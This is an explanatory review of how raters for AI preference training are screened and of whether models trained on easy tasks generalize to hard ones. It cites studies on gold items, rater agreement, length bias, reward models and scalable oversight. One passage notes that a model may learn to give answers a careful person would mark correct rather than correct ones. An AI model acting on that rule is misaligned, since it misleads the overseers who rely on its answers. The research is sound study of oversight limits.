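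These raters did the same kind of work in both parts of the study, so the result shows that accuracy lasts, not that accuracy on easy essays predicts accuracy on hard ones. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019), a later study of 46 experienced raters, suggests that the effect of calibration lasts through at least three days of scoring and that accuracy may depend on the type of essay question. If so, an employer should be cautious about using a calibration test on one type of question to predict accuracy on another.

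### Eight out of ten

In recent AI papers, researchers often require raters to get about 80% of test items right. For *SafeTutors*, a set of risky questions that students might ask an AI tutor, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) required the undergraduates who checked the science to score 80% on a ten-item test, and online workers to score 80% on a quiz. They chose doctoral students with at least two years' teaching experience for the harder job of deciding whether each question posed the intended risk to learning. They evidently did not expect a short test to establish that expertise.

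Researchers often say they use these tests to check care and understanding. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) wrote ten items to find people who "understand and carefully follow" their guidelines, and required a score above 80%, or at least nine correct. *CounterCount* (2026), which tests how well AI models count things in images, used a ten-image trial to screen out careless or inattentive raters. Raters had to reach 87.5% accuracy on at least eight images. Six of the ten showed an unusual number of something, so raters who assumed the usual number without counting would get them wrong.

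Test designers also tend to choose clear items. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) describes an exam of 21 items with unambiguous answers and a pass mark of 18. Of the 5,297 people who completed it, 1,138 passed, so most candidates can fail a test even when its items are unambiguous. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used four test questions picked from examples on which earlier raters had agreed very highly.

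A pass mark of eight out of ten does little to screen raters for effort and even less to screen them for skill. On two-choice items that any careful person gets right, a rater who guesses half the time will pass 53% of the time. A careful novice who gets 95% of the easy items right will pass 99% of the time, regardless of their accuracy on hard ones.

Hidden checks can be lenient too. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol for Difficult NLU Data* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) describes a reading-comprehension project that admitted anyone who got three of five questions right, and 60% of 200 people did. Gold items made up a tenth of the later work, and the researchers removed only seven raters for scoring below 50% on them.

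Some researchers make the screening test more like the real task. For *RiskCueBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models notice early signs of danger in videos, raters labelled 50 videos sampled from a set experts had already labelled. They had to match the experts on more than 98% of the category labels, and the researchers selected seven people. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), raters took an English test that mirrored the real task, and 5–10% of their later questions were attention checks.

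Some studies don't describe any test with known answers. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) recruited workers with approval rates above 95% and required them to spend at least five seconds on each task. It then used a statistical model to estimate each rater's competence from the labels, and repeatedly dropped the lowest-scoring rater until the rest agreed well enough. This guarantees agreement, but on hard items it could remove the one rater who was right. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how researchers report their use of raters, counts a past approval rate of 95% as a form of screening. So when researchers say they screened their raters, they may mean only that previous clients had accepted the raters' work.

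### When a chatbot takes the test

Easy gold items catch careless raters because guessing produces visible mistakes. A rater who pastes each item into a chatbot also avoids the work, but gets the easy items right.

We can add this to the mixture model. Suppose a rater judges a share θ of items carefully, gives a share φ (phi) to a chatbot and guesses the rest. If the chatbot's accuracy is c, the rater's accuracy is

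θq + φc + (1 − θ − φ)/2

On easy items, q and c are both close to 1, so an employer can estimate only the sum of θ and φ from the score. One rater might judge 90% of items carefully and guess the rest. Another might judge 20% carefully, give 70% to a chatbot and guess the rest. Both will get about 95% of easy items right. On hard items with a q of 0.6, the first will be right 59% of the time. The second will be right 73% of the time if the chatbot's accuracy on those items is 80%, but only 45% of the time if it is 40%. An employer can't predict these differences from the easy score, because the second rater's accuracy on hard items depends mostly on the chatbot.

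Raters who secretly use a chatbot may produce better labels. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a rater using GPT-4, now an old model, might have matched the experts better than the workers who passed every stage of the test did. But an employer who wants to know what people prefer would be collecting the chatbot's choices instead.

If several raters copy the same chatbot, they will make the same mistakes, so voting no longer helps. Their agreement will look like a sign of quality, and an employer who turns unanimous answers into gold items may add the chatbot's mistakes to the answer key.

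Repeated items are unlikely to expose these raters, since a chatbot will often give the same answer twice. Zhang and colleagues compared the time raters spent with the time needed to read the material. That check could catch some of them, but a rater can wait before submitting. A ban on outside tools would also block legitimate uses. Jung and colleagues told their raters that they might need such tools to verify facts, and a rater without database experience would need them to judge the two repairs from the opening example.

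## Do the tests used to hire raters for AI training pick people who judge hard comparisons well?

The published evidence doesn't show that these tests pick people who judge hard comparisons well. In the two best-documented cases, OpenAI selected raters partly for agreeing with its researchers, who often disagreed with one another on hard comparisons. Some recent projects instead hire people with degrees in the subject they will rate or test their knowledge of it. That makes sense if hard comparisons require such knowledge, but nobody has shown how much it improves accuracy in the projects described here.

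### From choices to rewards

In RLHF, a rater typically reads a prompt and chooses the better of two answers. The reward model trained on these choices gives every answer a score, r. Its predicted chance that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

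If raters choose answer A over answer B three times out of four, the best-fitting gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers is about 1.1. If coin tosses replaced half of the raters' choices, A would win 62.5% of the time and the gap would shrink to about 0.5, but A would still score higher. Random mistakes therefore weaken the signal without reversing it. Shared mistakes are more dangerous, because if most raters prefer the worse answer for being longer or sounding more confident, the reward model will learn to score that answer higher.

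To catch mistakes that raters share, a test needs an answer key that doesn't come from the raters, and most comparisons have none. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by using their own judgments as the standard. They wanted a model to write the best possible summaries of Reddit posts "according to our judgments", so a rater who agreed with them was accurate by definition. They hired raters because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves.

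Testing raters on how often they agree with the developer is reasonable when the developer is entitled to decide what counts as a good answer. It can also reveal problems that don't show up when raters are compared only with each other. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the original, but the researchers thought the results were fairly poor.

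Agreement with researchers is a worse substitute for accuracy on questions of fact, such as which database repair will work. Suppose the researchers' key is wrong on a fifth of the test items. A rater who answers every item correctly will score 80%. Another rater, who shares the researchers' mistakes but departs from their key at random on a fifth of the items, will also score 80% but be right on only 68%.

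### When researchers disagree

New raters on the summary project completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest.

The researchers agreed with one another on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, in which one summary came from a person and the other from a model trained to imitate human-written ones. On the hardest, which compared two summaries from a single model trained with reinforcement learning, they agreed about 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

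We can estimate how far this disagreement would distort a test. If every comparison has a right answer, and two researchers each find it with probability p and make independent mistakes, they will agree with probability

A = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 80% then implies that each researcher is right about 89% of the time, and a rate of 65% implies about 77%. A perfect rater graded against one researcher's answers would therefore appear to get nearly a quarter of the hardest comparisons wrong.

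Errors in the key also make raters look more alike. Two raters who are right 80% and 70% of the time on the hardest comparisons would agree with the researcher about 66% and 61% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, an employer would need about 290 comparisons from each rater with a perfect key, but about 1,200 with one researcher's answers as the key.

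When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some may simply have given in, but the increase suggests that many disagreements arose because someone had missed something. Answers that several researchers have discussed would probably make a better key than one researcher's first choice.

Raters' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient raters on the most difficult comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient raters on the easiest. The range therefore doesn't show how much raters differed on hard comparisons.

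Stiennon and colleagues also tried leaving out the raters who agreed with them less, but this did not improve the reward model. Range restriction may be part of the reason, because everyone in the data had already passed the entrance test. Leaving raters out also reduces the training data, and even a rater who is right 65% of the time supplies more correct labels than incorrect ones.

Using the most common choice of three raters instead of a single rater's choice raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. These figures are close to what we would expect if raters and researchers made mistakes independently. If each person were right 83% of the time, a single rater would agree with a researcher 72% of the time. A majority of three raters would be right 92% of the time but would match a researcher only 78% of the time, because the researcher also makes mistakes.

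### What InstructGPT's test selected for

OpenAI used a broader test for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. They selected them on four criteria:

| Criterion | Approximate cutoff |
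|---|---|
| Agreement with researchers on which texts were sensitive | 75% |
| Agreement with researchers when ranking answers | 75% |
| Quality of the candidate's own answers to sensitive prompts | 6 out of 7 |
| Topics and cultural groups for which the candidate felt able to identify sensitive speech | None |

Only the ranking criterion closely resembles comparing answers. The other criteria helped find people who would notice harmful or upsetting content, which was one of the researchers' main aims.

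The 75% cutoff for rankings also suggests that the test comparisons were fairly clear. In the summary project, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on one large set of comparisons. If the test had been that hard, a researcher scored against a colleague's answers would have been about as likely to fail as to pass.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired raters from the same suppliers without giving them the test. The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the unscreened raters 77.3%. The margins of error are 1.5 and 1.3 points, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

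Raters can agree more often and still be less accurate, so the screened raters' lower agreement doesn't show that the test picked worse raters. Suppose the screened raters each get 84% of comparisons right and make independent mistakes. They will agree about 73% of the time. If the unscreened raters each independently choose the longer answer 87% of the time, regardless of its quality, they will agree about 77% of the time. But if the longer answer is better in 60% of comparisons, they will be right about 57% of the time.

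Answer length can strongly affect raters' choices in real comparisons. *JudgmentBench* (2026) regenerated the worse answer in 300 pairs to reverse which answer was longer, then had returning raters judge the new pairs. It estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the raters' original advantage over chance in choosing the better answer. If so, much of their apparent skill came from favoring longer answers, which would mislead them whenever the worse answer was longer.

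The InstructGPT result may also have a more ordinary explanation. The unscreened raters produced no training data, so the two sets of raters may have judged different comparisons. The screening was also meant to produce a team that could collectively recognise sensitive content about many groups, and such a team might disagree more often for good reasons.

The figures also don't show that the test picks better raters, because they are consistent with the screened raters being either more accurate or less accurate than the other group. To find out which is true, the researchers would have needed both groups to judge the same hard comparisons, with independently verified answers.

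Which choice counted as right also depended on the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who followed one set of instructions perfectly could score badly under the other.

The unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did, so screening probably had little effect on the overall result. But two groups can rank models in the same order while disagreeing about many individual answers.

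### Where crowd workers and experts choose differently

In the MultiPref dataset, two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons of answers from six AI models. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts also agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these, usually because one group called a tie. They picked opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 comparisons. Both groups' labels still ranked the six models in the same order.

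A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so these differences could affect it even when they don't affect the ranking of models. Jha did not train reward models to test this.

Jha calls the 9.2% a minimum because comparisons on which both groups are unanimous tend to be easier. That is plausible, but the figure for the whole dataset depends on how disagreements between two people in the same group are counted, and the experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons. If every such disagreement counts as a tie, the two groups pick opposite winners on only 2.5% of comparisons. Other rules raise that share to as much as 29.8%.

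An older experiment, reported in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), gave the same 209 pairs of answers to highly educated in-house raters, who had been through several rounds of training, and to outside raters from the public. The two groups gave the same verdict, including ties, on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. Here too, most differences involved a tie.

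Both studies show that the choice of raters affects the labels, but neither shows which group was more accurate. Experts' choices are better evidence on technical questions, but they can't serve as an answer key when two experts disagree half the time.

Agreement with AI judges doesn't settle the question either. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the trained raters 64% of the time and with the outside raters 44% of the time on 85 pairs, chosen mainly because the two groups had disagreed on them. Jha found the opposite with three newer models, which agreed with MultiPref's crowd workers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with its experts.

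### Are close contests hard ones?

If experts have an advantage mainly on hard comparisons, we might expect them to disagree with crowd workers most often there. Jha treated comparisons as harder when the two models were closer in overall quality, and divided them into three groups on that basis. Disagreement did not increase with difficulty. Experts and crowd workers gave different verdicts on 51.4% of comparisons between the least closely matched models, 50.3% in the middle group and 48.1% between the most closely matched.

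These figures may be based on the wrong tie-breaking rule. They average 49.9%, but the paper gives an overall rate of 44.9% for its own rule and 49.8% for a different rule, which it describes as hypothetical. The pattern might be similar under the intended rule, but confirming that would require repeating the calculation.

The quality gap between two models is also a poor measure of how hard a comparison is. Two equally good models can give one correct answer and one obviously wrong one, and a strong model and a weak one can both answer a simple question perfectly. Suppose the quality of each model's answers varies with a standard deviation of 1, and a pair is close if the two answers differ by less than 0.5. About 28% of pairs will be close if the models are equally good on average, 26% if their averages differ by 0.5, and 22% if they differ by 1. Sorting comparisons by the gap between models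 would therefore hardly separate the close pairs from the rest. MultiPref may have had the same problem, because the win rates of its six models spanned only about 20 percentage points.

Even the true difference in quality between two answers doesn't determine how hard they are to compare. If one database repair solves the problem and the other destroys the customer's records, the difference is enormous, but a rater who knows nothing about databases can't see it. By contrast, two good replies to a thank-you note may be nearly equal in quality, and choosing the worse one hardly matters.

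Other studies do link close comparisons to disagreement. In the summary project, researchers agreed least when both summaries came from the same model. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found that experts agreed less when the systems they were comparing were close in quality. The five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, ranked long reports on computer science questions in sets of three, spending 45 to 50 minutes on each set. They could declare ties, and they agreed 55.0% of the time.

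These results don't necessarily conflict with Jha's, because they measure agreement within a group of similar people, whereas Jha compared two groups. When a comparison is so close that everyone is uncertain, experts will disagree more with one another but may judge it little better than the crowd. When a comparison depends on technical knowledge, experts may agree with one another and differ from the crowd. A test meant to find people who can judge hard comparisons needs to include some that depend on technical knowledge.

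### Records, knowledge tests and degrees

Researchers often don't describe how they screened their raters. *Who Annotates in NLP?* used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from papers on language technology. From 2018 to 2021, the papers described screening crowd workers in 186 tasks, and crowd workers did all the labelling in 358, so roughly half described any screening. From 2022 to 2025, the counts were 341 and 476, or perhaps 70%. The true shares may be slightly lower, because some of the screened workers may have belonged to mixed teams. Papers mentioned training the raters for only 18.7% of all tasks.

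Those shares include screening by approval rate alone, and the survey didn't record whether researchers checked that people who passed were more accurate than those who failed.

*PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI judges on questions about very long videos, required its human raters to have an approval rate of at least 95% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 1,000 approved tasks and the site's "Masters" status. They also had to live in a mostly English-speaking country. None of these requirements tests whether someone can choose the better of two answers about a video.

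Nevertheless, in 93.0% of the ratings, raters favored the answer that the researchers intended to be better. The researchers had found the relevant moments in each video and underlined the differences between the answers, so raters didn't have to search hours of video for a subtle mistake. Simplifying the job may sometimes improve accuracy more than a stricter entrance test, but without a group of unscreened raters, we can't tell how much the screening contributed.

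*HPSv3* (2025), a paper on a reward model for images, tested applicants' judgment more directly. Twenty professional artists labelled 600 pairs of images, with 80% agreement. Applicants had to choose correctly on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from this set. Someone guessing at random would pass less than 1% of the time, so the test is good at excluding people who make no effort, but it is less good at recognising skill. If the 80% means a typical artist would match the answer key on 80% of the pairs, that artist would fail 37% of the time.

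The project then had 9 to 19 raters judge each pair and trained the model only on pairs with a confidence level above 95%. This filter probably removed many mistakes, but it also removed the pairs on which raters disagreed. The quality of the remaining labels therefore doesn't show whether the entrance test found people who could judge those harder pairs.

Some projects test knowledge instead. For *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), raters judged videos explaining research papers. To judge the videos about a paper, they first had to correctly answer at least seven of ten questions on the background knowledge it required. Such a test could have shown that the rater in the database example lacked that knowledge. But someone can understand a subject and still judge explanations poorly, perhaps because they no longer notice what confuses beginners. Raters were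 also told to rely only on their own knowledge, but they could have ignored this and used a chatbot.

Hiring by degree is simpler, and a chatbot can't easily help someone fake a degree that the employer verifies. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) used 46 contractors, paid $35 an hour, who each had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject of the documents they graded. A separate team could remove anyone who failed attention checks or rarely agreed with the others, and it removed one person. Adding that person's 14 reviews back to the other 933 changed the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%. Fourteen reviews are too few to show whether the checks could identify poor judges.

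*Who Annotates in NLP?* suggests that research projects are relying more on qualified people. The share of tasks done entirely by crowd workers fell from 46.7% in 2018–2021 to 25.0% in 2022–2025, while the share using raters with specialised knowledge rose from 19.2% to 37.2%. The second trend is less certain because an AI model classified the raters' expertise, and it matched the researchers' agreed description in only 53% of the tasks checked.

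A degree suggests that a rater has knowledge that some hard comparisons require, but a computer science degree doesn't guarantee knowledge of databases. A degree may also matter less for choosing between answers than for other work. *JudgmentBench* cites earlier evidence that novices can be as reliable and accurate as experienced raters at comparing two things. Its own raters differed a lot, so an employer could still gain by finding the best ones, but experience may not identify them.

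Neither these studies nor the experiment by Liu and colleagues reports how well raters' entrance scores predicted their accuracy on hard comparisons with independently checked answers. AI developers and labelling companies may have unpublished figures on this. The published evidence doesn't show how much better a rater who passes one of these tests will be at hard comparisons, and it gives no good reason to prefer a knowledge test to a degree when hiring raters.

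## Can AI models supervised only on easy tasks be relied on for hard ones?

If employers can't tell which raters judge hard comparisons well, developers could try to do without human judgments of those comparisons. People would label only the tasks they can check, and the trained model would apply what it learned to the tasks they can't. When the model does well on those harder tasks, researchers call it easy-to-hard generalization. This often works when the hard tasks are of the same kind as the easy ones and only somewhat harder. The benefit tends to shrink as the gap in difficulty widens, and nobody can measure it directly on tasks whose answers nobody can check.

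In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the alignment researcher Jan Leike described generalization from easy tasks as one of two ways to supervise AI on tasks too hard for people to judge. In the other, scalable oversight, people still judge the answers but get help, for example from a model that points out flaws. With generalization, nobody has to judge the hard answers. In the most extreme version, a developer would collect ordinary human feedback and hope that the model had understood human values well enough to apply them everywhere. Leike was sceptical of that version but thought researchers should test it.

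### Models that answer and models that judge

In RLHF, either the answering model or the reward model could generalize from easy tasks to hard ones. A developer could train the answering model on simple database faults with known repairs, then ask it to repair a hard fault, such as records lost under heavy load. Alternatively, they could train a reward model to recognise good repairs of simple faults, then use it to score several proposed repairs of the hard one. Using the reward model this way may work better, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

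But some evidence suggests that judging doesn't always carry over well. Leike described OpenAI experiments in which a small model stood in for the human rater. Researchers trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model became more accurate than its teacher on a range of language tasks, but it barely improved on its teacher at reward modelling, which involves judging answers. The experiments show that good results on ordinary questions may not extend to judging answers. They didn't test easy-to-hard generalization directly, because the small model's labels could be wrong on easy and hard examples alike.

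### How much of the gap easy training closes

Early results were encouraging for models that answer questions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used four sets of questions: school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, trivia that requires combining facts, and arithmetic word problems. They measured hardness in seven ways, six based on human measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps, and one based on how well other models could predict the answer.

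Their main model, Llama-2 70b, has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It had learned from a large body of text but had not been further trained to follow instructions. The researchers taught it by putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, training a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, or adjusting a small set of added parameters. The last two methods used 160 examples.

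They then compared accuracy on hard questions after easy training, after hard training and with no training, using a measure called the supervision gap recovered:

(Easy − Untrained) / (Hard − Untrained)

Suppose an untrained model gets 40% of hard questions right. Training it on easy questions raises this to 55%, while training it on hard ones instead raises it to 60%. Easy training therefore recovers 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap. Hase and colleagues usually found that it recovered between 70% and 100%. But a model that recovers most of the gap can still be unreliable, as the one in this example gets 45% of hard questions wrong.

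Training on easy items could even be the better choice on a limited budget. In comparisons that assumed hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, spending the same amount on easy labels gave better accuracy on hard questions more often than not. Easy labels also did better in one test where 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. An employer whose raters struggle with difficult items might therefore get a better model by collecting only easy labels.

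The benefit declined when the examples were far easier than the test questions. On college science and mathematics questions, examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap, while examples from third-grade science recovered 57%.

### Easy judgments of harder mathematics

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, also tested reward models, using competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They provided solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. Some of their reward models scored every step of a solution, so a long solution could be checked as a series of smaller judgments.

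Long problems remain difficult even when a reward model checks each step. If it judges 98% of steps correctly and its errors are independent, it will judge every step correctly in 94% of three-step solutions but only 78% of twelve-step ones. Its scores can still help choose among many solutions. Suppose a model writes seven solutions to a problem. Four reach the answer 12, with scores of 0.2 each, and three reach 15, with scores of 0.6 each. The answer 12 wins a simple vote, but 15 has the higher total score, 1.8 to 0.8.

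A 34b model trained only on easy problems got 52.5% of the 500 test problems right when a reward model was used to choose among 1,024 solutions per problem. Simple voting among 256 solutions reached at most 46.0% for a model of the same size, also trained only on easy problems. Sun and colleagues found that the reward model's advantage over simple voting was larger on harder problems.

They also used reward models to train a 7b answering model, which reached 34.0% with one answer per problem. The 34.0% and 52.5% figures both include easy test problems. For the 7b model, the researchers gave separate results:

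| 7b model | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on solutions to levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Trained on solutions to all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |

The percentages imply that 262 of the 500 problems were hard. Reinforcement learning raised the number of hard problems solved from 39 to 42 and the number of easy ones from 105 to 128. Almost all of the improvement was on easy problems, the kind people had supplied answers for. The model solved six more hard problems than the one trained on solutions to all levels, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

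It is also unclear whether the reward model's judgments of hard problems produced the improvement. A model trained with one method, iterative DPO, solved 42 hard problems when it practised only on easy ones. It solved 28 when the researchers added hard problems and relied on the reward model alone to judge the answers.

The evidence for choosing among finished answers is stronger. In a coding test, Sun and colleagues trained a 34b model and its reward model on introductory problems only. With one attempt per problem, the model fully solved 3.3% of interview-level problems and none of the competition-level ones. When the reward model chose from 16 attempts, the figures rose to 10.7% and 3.0%. Choosing at random would have left the expected accuracy unchanged, so the reward model had learned something that applied to harder problems, though about nine in ten interview-level problems remained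 unsolved.

### Ten levels instead of two

Dividing tasks into only two or three difficulty levels can hide how quickly the benefit of training on easy tasks fades. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses ten levels and six datasets, which cover school science, arithmetic, competition mathematics, advanced questions in many subjects, varied reasoning puzzles, and long stories such as murder mysteries.

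To estimate difficulty, the researchers collected existing results for each dataset from between 4,354 and 5,870 AI models. They fitted the Rasch model because more flexible IRT models gave unstable results. One of those rated questions that no AI model could answer as about medium difficulty. The Rasch ranking of questions hardly changed when the researchers used only a quarter of the AI models. They then sorted each dataset's questions by difficulty and split them into ten equal bins.

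Next they trained seven instruction-following models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time, and tested each trained model on the other nine bins. They compared each result with the same model's accuracy before this training.

Models usually improved most on bins close to the one they were trained on. On the advanced questions, a 14b model trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins, but its performance quickly worsened from about the middle of the difficulty scale upwards. Across the datasets, training on a distant bin, whether easier or harder, sometimes left a model less accurate than it had been before. On the reasoning puzzles, for example, training on the hardest bin reduced accuracy on easy questions.

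The pattern varied between datasets. Training made almost no difference on school science, whichever bins the researchers used. On arithmetic, the benefit spread moderately well across difficulty levels in the Qwen models but not in the Llama models. Some training sets were also small. The dataset of long stories had 756 questions, or about 76 per bin, so a weak result there may partly reflect a lack of examples.

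### Why the findings seem to conflict

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated generalization because they mostly defined difficulty by human standards, and people and models often find different questions hard. A training set that looks easy to people may include questions that are hard for models. Wide difficulty categories could also have made generalization look better, because many "hard" questions might be only slightly harder than the "easy" ones.

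These explanations are plausible, but they don't fully explain the results, because easy training still worked well when Hase and colleagues also measured difficulty by models' performance. The two studies agree that easy training helps less when the gap in difficulty between training and test tasks is wider, since third-grade examples helped less than eighth-grade ones.

The studies also asked different questions. Hase and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of hard training a model could get from easy training. Kordi and colleagues measured whether training improved a model that could already follow instructions. An invented example shows how much the starting point matters:

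| Accuracy on hard questions | Before training | After easy training | After hard training | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without instruction training | 40% | 55% | 60% | 75% |
| Model with instruction training | 58% | 57% | 60% | −50% |

Easy training looks like a success for the first model and a failure for the second, even though the second is more accurate afterward. Much of the first model's improvement could come from learning to do things the second already did, such as answering the question asked.

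The training methods may matter too. Hase and colleagues left most or all of the model's parameters unchanged, while Kordi and colleagues adjusted all of them and trained on the examples five times. More extensive training on a narrow set of questions could damage abilities the model already had.

Kordi and colleagues present their results as a challenge to Sun and colleagues as well, but they tested only answering models, and Sun's main claim was about reward models. Kordi's competition mathematics problems also all came from level 5, so even the easiest bin would have counted as hard in Sun's experiment. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a reward model trained on levels 1 to 3 can judge solutions to levels 4 and 5.

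### Longer problems and different problems

Some hard tasks are only longer versions of easy ones. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), models trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with up to three rotations also solved some with four or five. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on 802 simpler planning problems improved models' performance on harder ones with every method tested except ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

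The same planning study found almost no improvement, and sometimes a decline, when the researchers presented the procedure in a different form. So a model may learn to carry out more steps without learning to apply the method elsewhere. This matters for the database question because it may differ from simple faults in kind as well as length.

When reliable hard examples exist, leaving them out of training can make a model less accurate. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) compared equal amounts of easy and hard training data for translation that must use particular terms. Accuracy on the terms was 78.7% with only easy examples and 89.9% with only hard ones. A mixture in which a quarter of the examples were hard achieved 71% of that improvement, so a developer may gain a lot by paying experts for a modest number of hard labels.

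Training on hard examples alone isn't always best either. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained models with guidance from a teacher model. Those that practised only on grade-school mathematics or only on extremely hard problems generally did worse than those that practised on a wide mixture.

### What a model might have learned from easy labels

The hard questions in these studies had known answers, because the researchers needed them to measure accuracy. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort can settle, such as unsolved scientific problems. Neither they nor Kordi and colleagues could rule out that their models had seen some of the test questions, with answers, in the training text.

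A model that hasn't memorised the answers may still have the knowledge it needs. Hase and colleagues think that easy examples brought out existing knowledge, and don't claim that they taught the models entirely new skills. Suppose a model was trained on a manual that explains why a database loses records under heavy load, but tends to imitate confident posts from internet forums. A few easy examples of correct answers might make it rely on the manual instead. If nothing in its training data explained the fault, the examples couldn't supply that knowledge.

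Labels on easy questions can also fit more than one rule. A model might learn to give correct answers, or to give answers that a careful person would mark as correct. On easy questions both rules lead to the same answers, so we can't tell from the labels which one the model learned. On a hard question, the two rules give different answers if the person would choose the more polished of two repairs and that repair is wrong.

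In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether such distractions cause mistakes. In their easy-to-hard method, they trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, using true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used it to identify correct solutions to arithmetic word problems. They also tested methods that used no correct labels.

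When the researchers added to each problem a sentence in which a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for most methods. Changing the punctuation or tense usually had a much smaller effect. In another test, they asked whether political statements were factually correct, but almost every method's predictions followed the statements' political leaning more closely than whether they were correct.

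The methods also gave confident answers where no correct answer existed. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to arithmetic problems with political opinions, which they wanted the methods to score as neither true nor false. None of the easy-to-hard or label-free methods was much more confident about the arithmetic than about the opinions. Their confidence would therefore do little to help an employer decide which answers to check.

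The easy-to-hard method had one clear success, which was telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training only on comparisons of numbers. With a 70b model, it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With an 8b model, it did so only 67% of the time. No other method without correct labels exceeded 75% when at least 99% of its training examples were safe.

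These experiments don't show that all easy-to-hard training is this fragile, because the researchers didn't retrain the models themselves and the models couldn't reason in words before answering. Canavan and colleagues mainly warn that ordinary tests wouldn't reveal such failures, because the usual datasets contain few strong distractions and every question in them has an answer.

### Tasks without an answer key

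Most successes so far come from subjects where answers are easy to check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of ways to train models with less human labelling, finds the evidence concentrated in mathematics and computer code.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether training on checkable mathematics improves open-ended conversation. They gave copies of a 4b model 5,000 prompts each. One copy earned rewards for correct final answers to competition problems, and another earned a reward model's scores for its replies to conversational prompts. An AI judge then compared each copy's replies with those of another model on two standard tests. The table shows how often the judge preferred the copy's replies:

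| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Checkable mathematics | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Conversation with a reward model | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Mathematics training produced 45% of the improvement that conversation training did on one test and 71% on the other. Using a larger number of checkable questions didn't seem to close the gap. A model trained on 46 times as many questions, drawn from many subjects, scored 30.3% and 65.0%.

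The scores reflect an AI judge's preferences, which may partly overlap with the reward model's. Longer replies and heavier formatting don't explain the gap, since it remained on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for both. But the experiment had no independent answer key, so it can't show which replies were actually better.

Leike is still hopeful about alignment but doesn't consider this problem solved. In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay, Leike wrote that Anthropic's researchers had made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite spending much of 2025 on them. That work was on scalable oversight rather than easy-to-hard generalization. Leike's optimism rests partly on a more modest goal, building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and can take over the harder problems. People could still read and understand such a model's work, so its training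 wouldn't have to generalize as far beyond what they can check.

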